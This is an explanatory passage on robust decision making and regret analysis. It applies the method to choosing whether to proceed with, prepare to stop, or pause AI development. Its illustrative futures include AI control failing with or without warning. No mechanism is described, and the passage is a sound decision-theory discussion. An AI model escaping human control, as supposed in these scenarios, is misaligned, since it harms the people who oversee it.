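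In robust decision making, analysts start with the plans instead of the odds. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, identify the conditions under which it does badly, and redesign it to cope with them. They often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The example below uses made-up losses, with the regret in brackets.

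| Plan | AI stays controllable | Control fails after clear warnings | Control fails without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 (0) | 100 (90) | 100 (70) | 90 |
| Go ahead, but be ready to stop | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Pause now | 30 (30) | 30 (20) | 30 (0) | 30 |

Pausing has the smallest maximum regret. If the analysts leave out the future in which control fails without warning, being ready to stop becomes the best plan, with a maximum regret of 5. So the choice depends on whether to include that future, and people who disagree about P(doom) will probably disagree about that too. The method also can't test a plan against a future that nobody has thought of. The losses are as debatable as any probability. If extinction counted as a loss of a million instead of 100, almost any precaution would look justified.

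The method is most useful for improving the plans. Suppose two people expect clear warnings if control of AI is going to fail, but one puts the chance of failure at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Being ready to stop loses 5 units of value if AI stays controllable and saves 90 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above about 5%. The first person would choose it and the second wouldn't. If engineers could reduce the loss from 5 units to 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 0.11%, and both would choose it.
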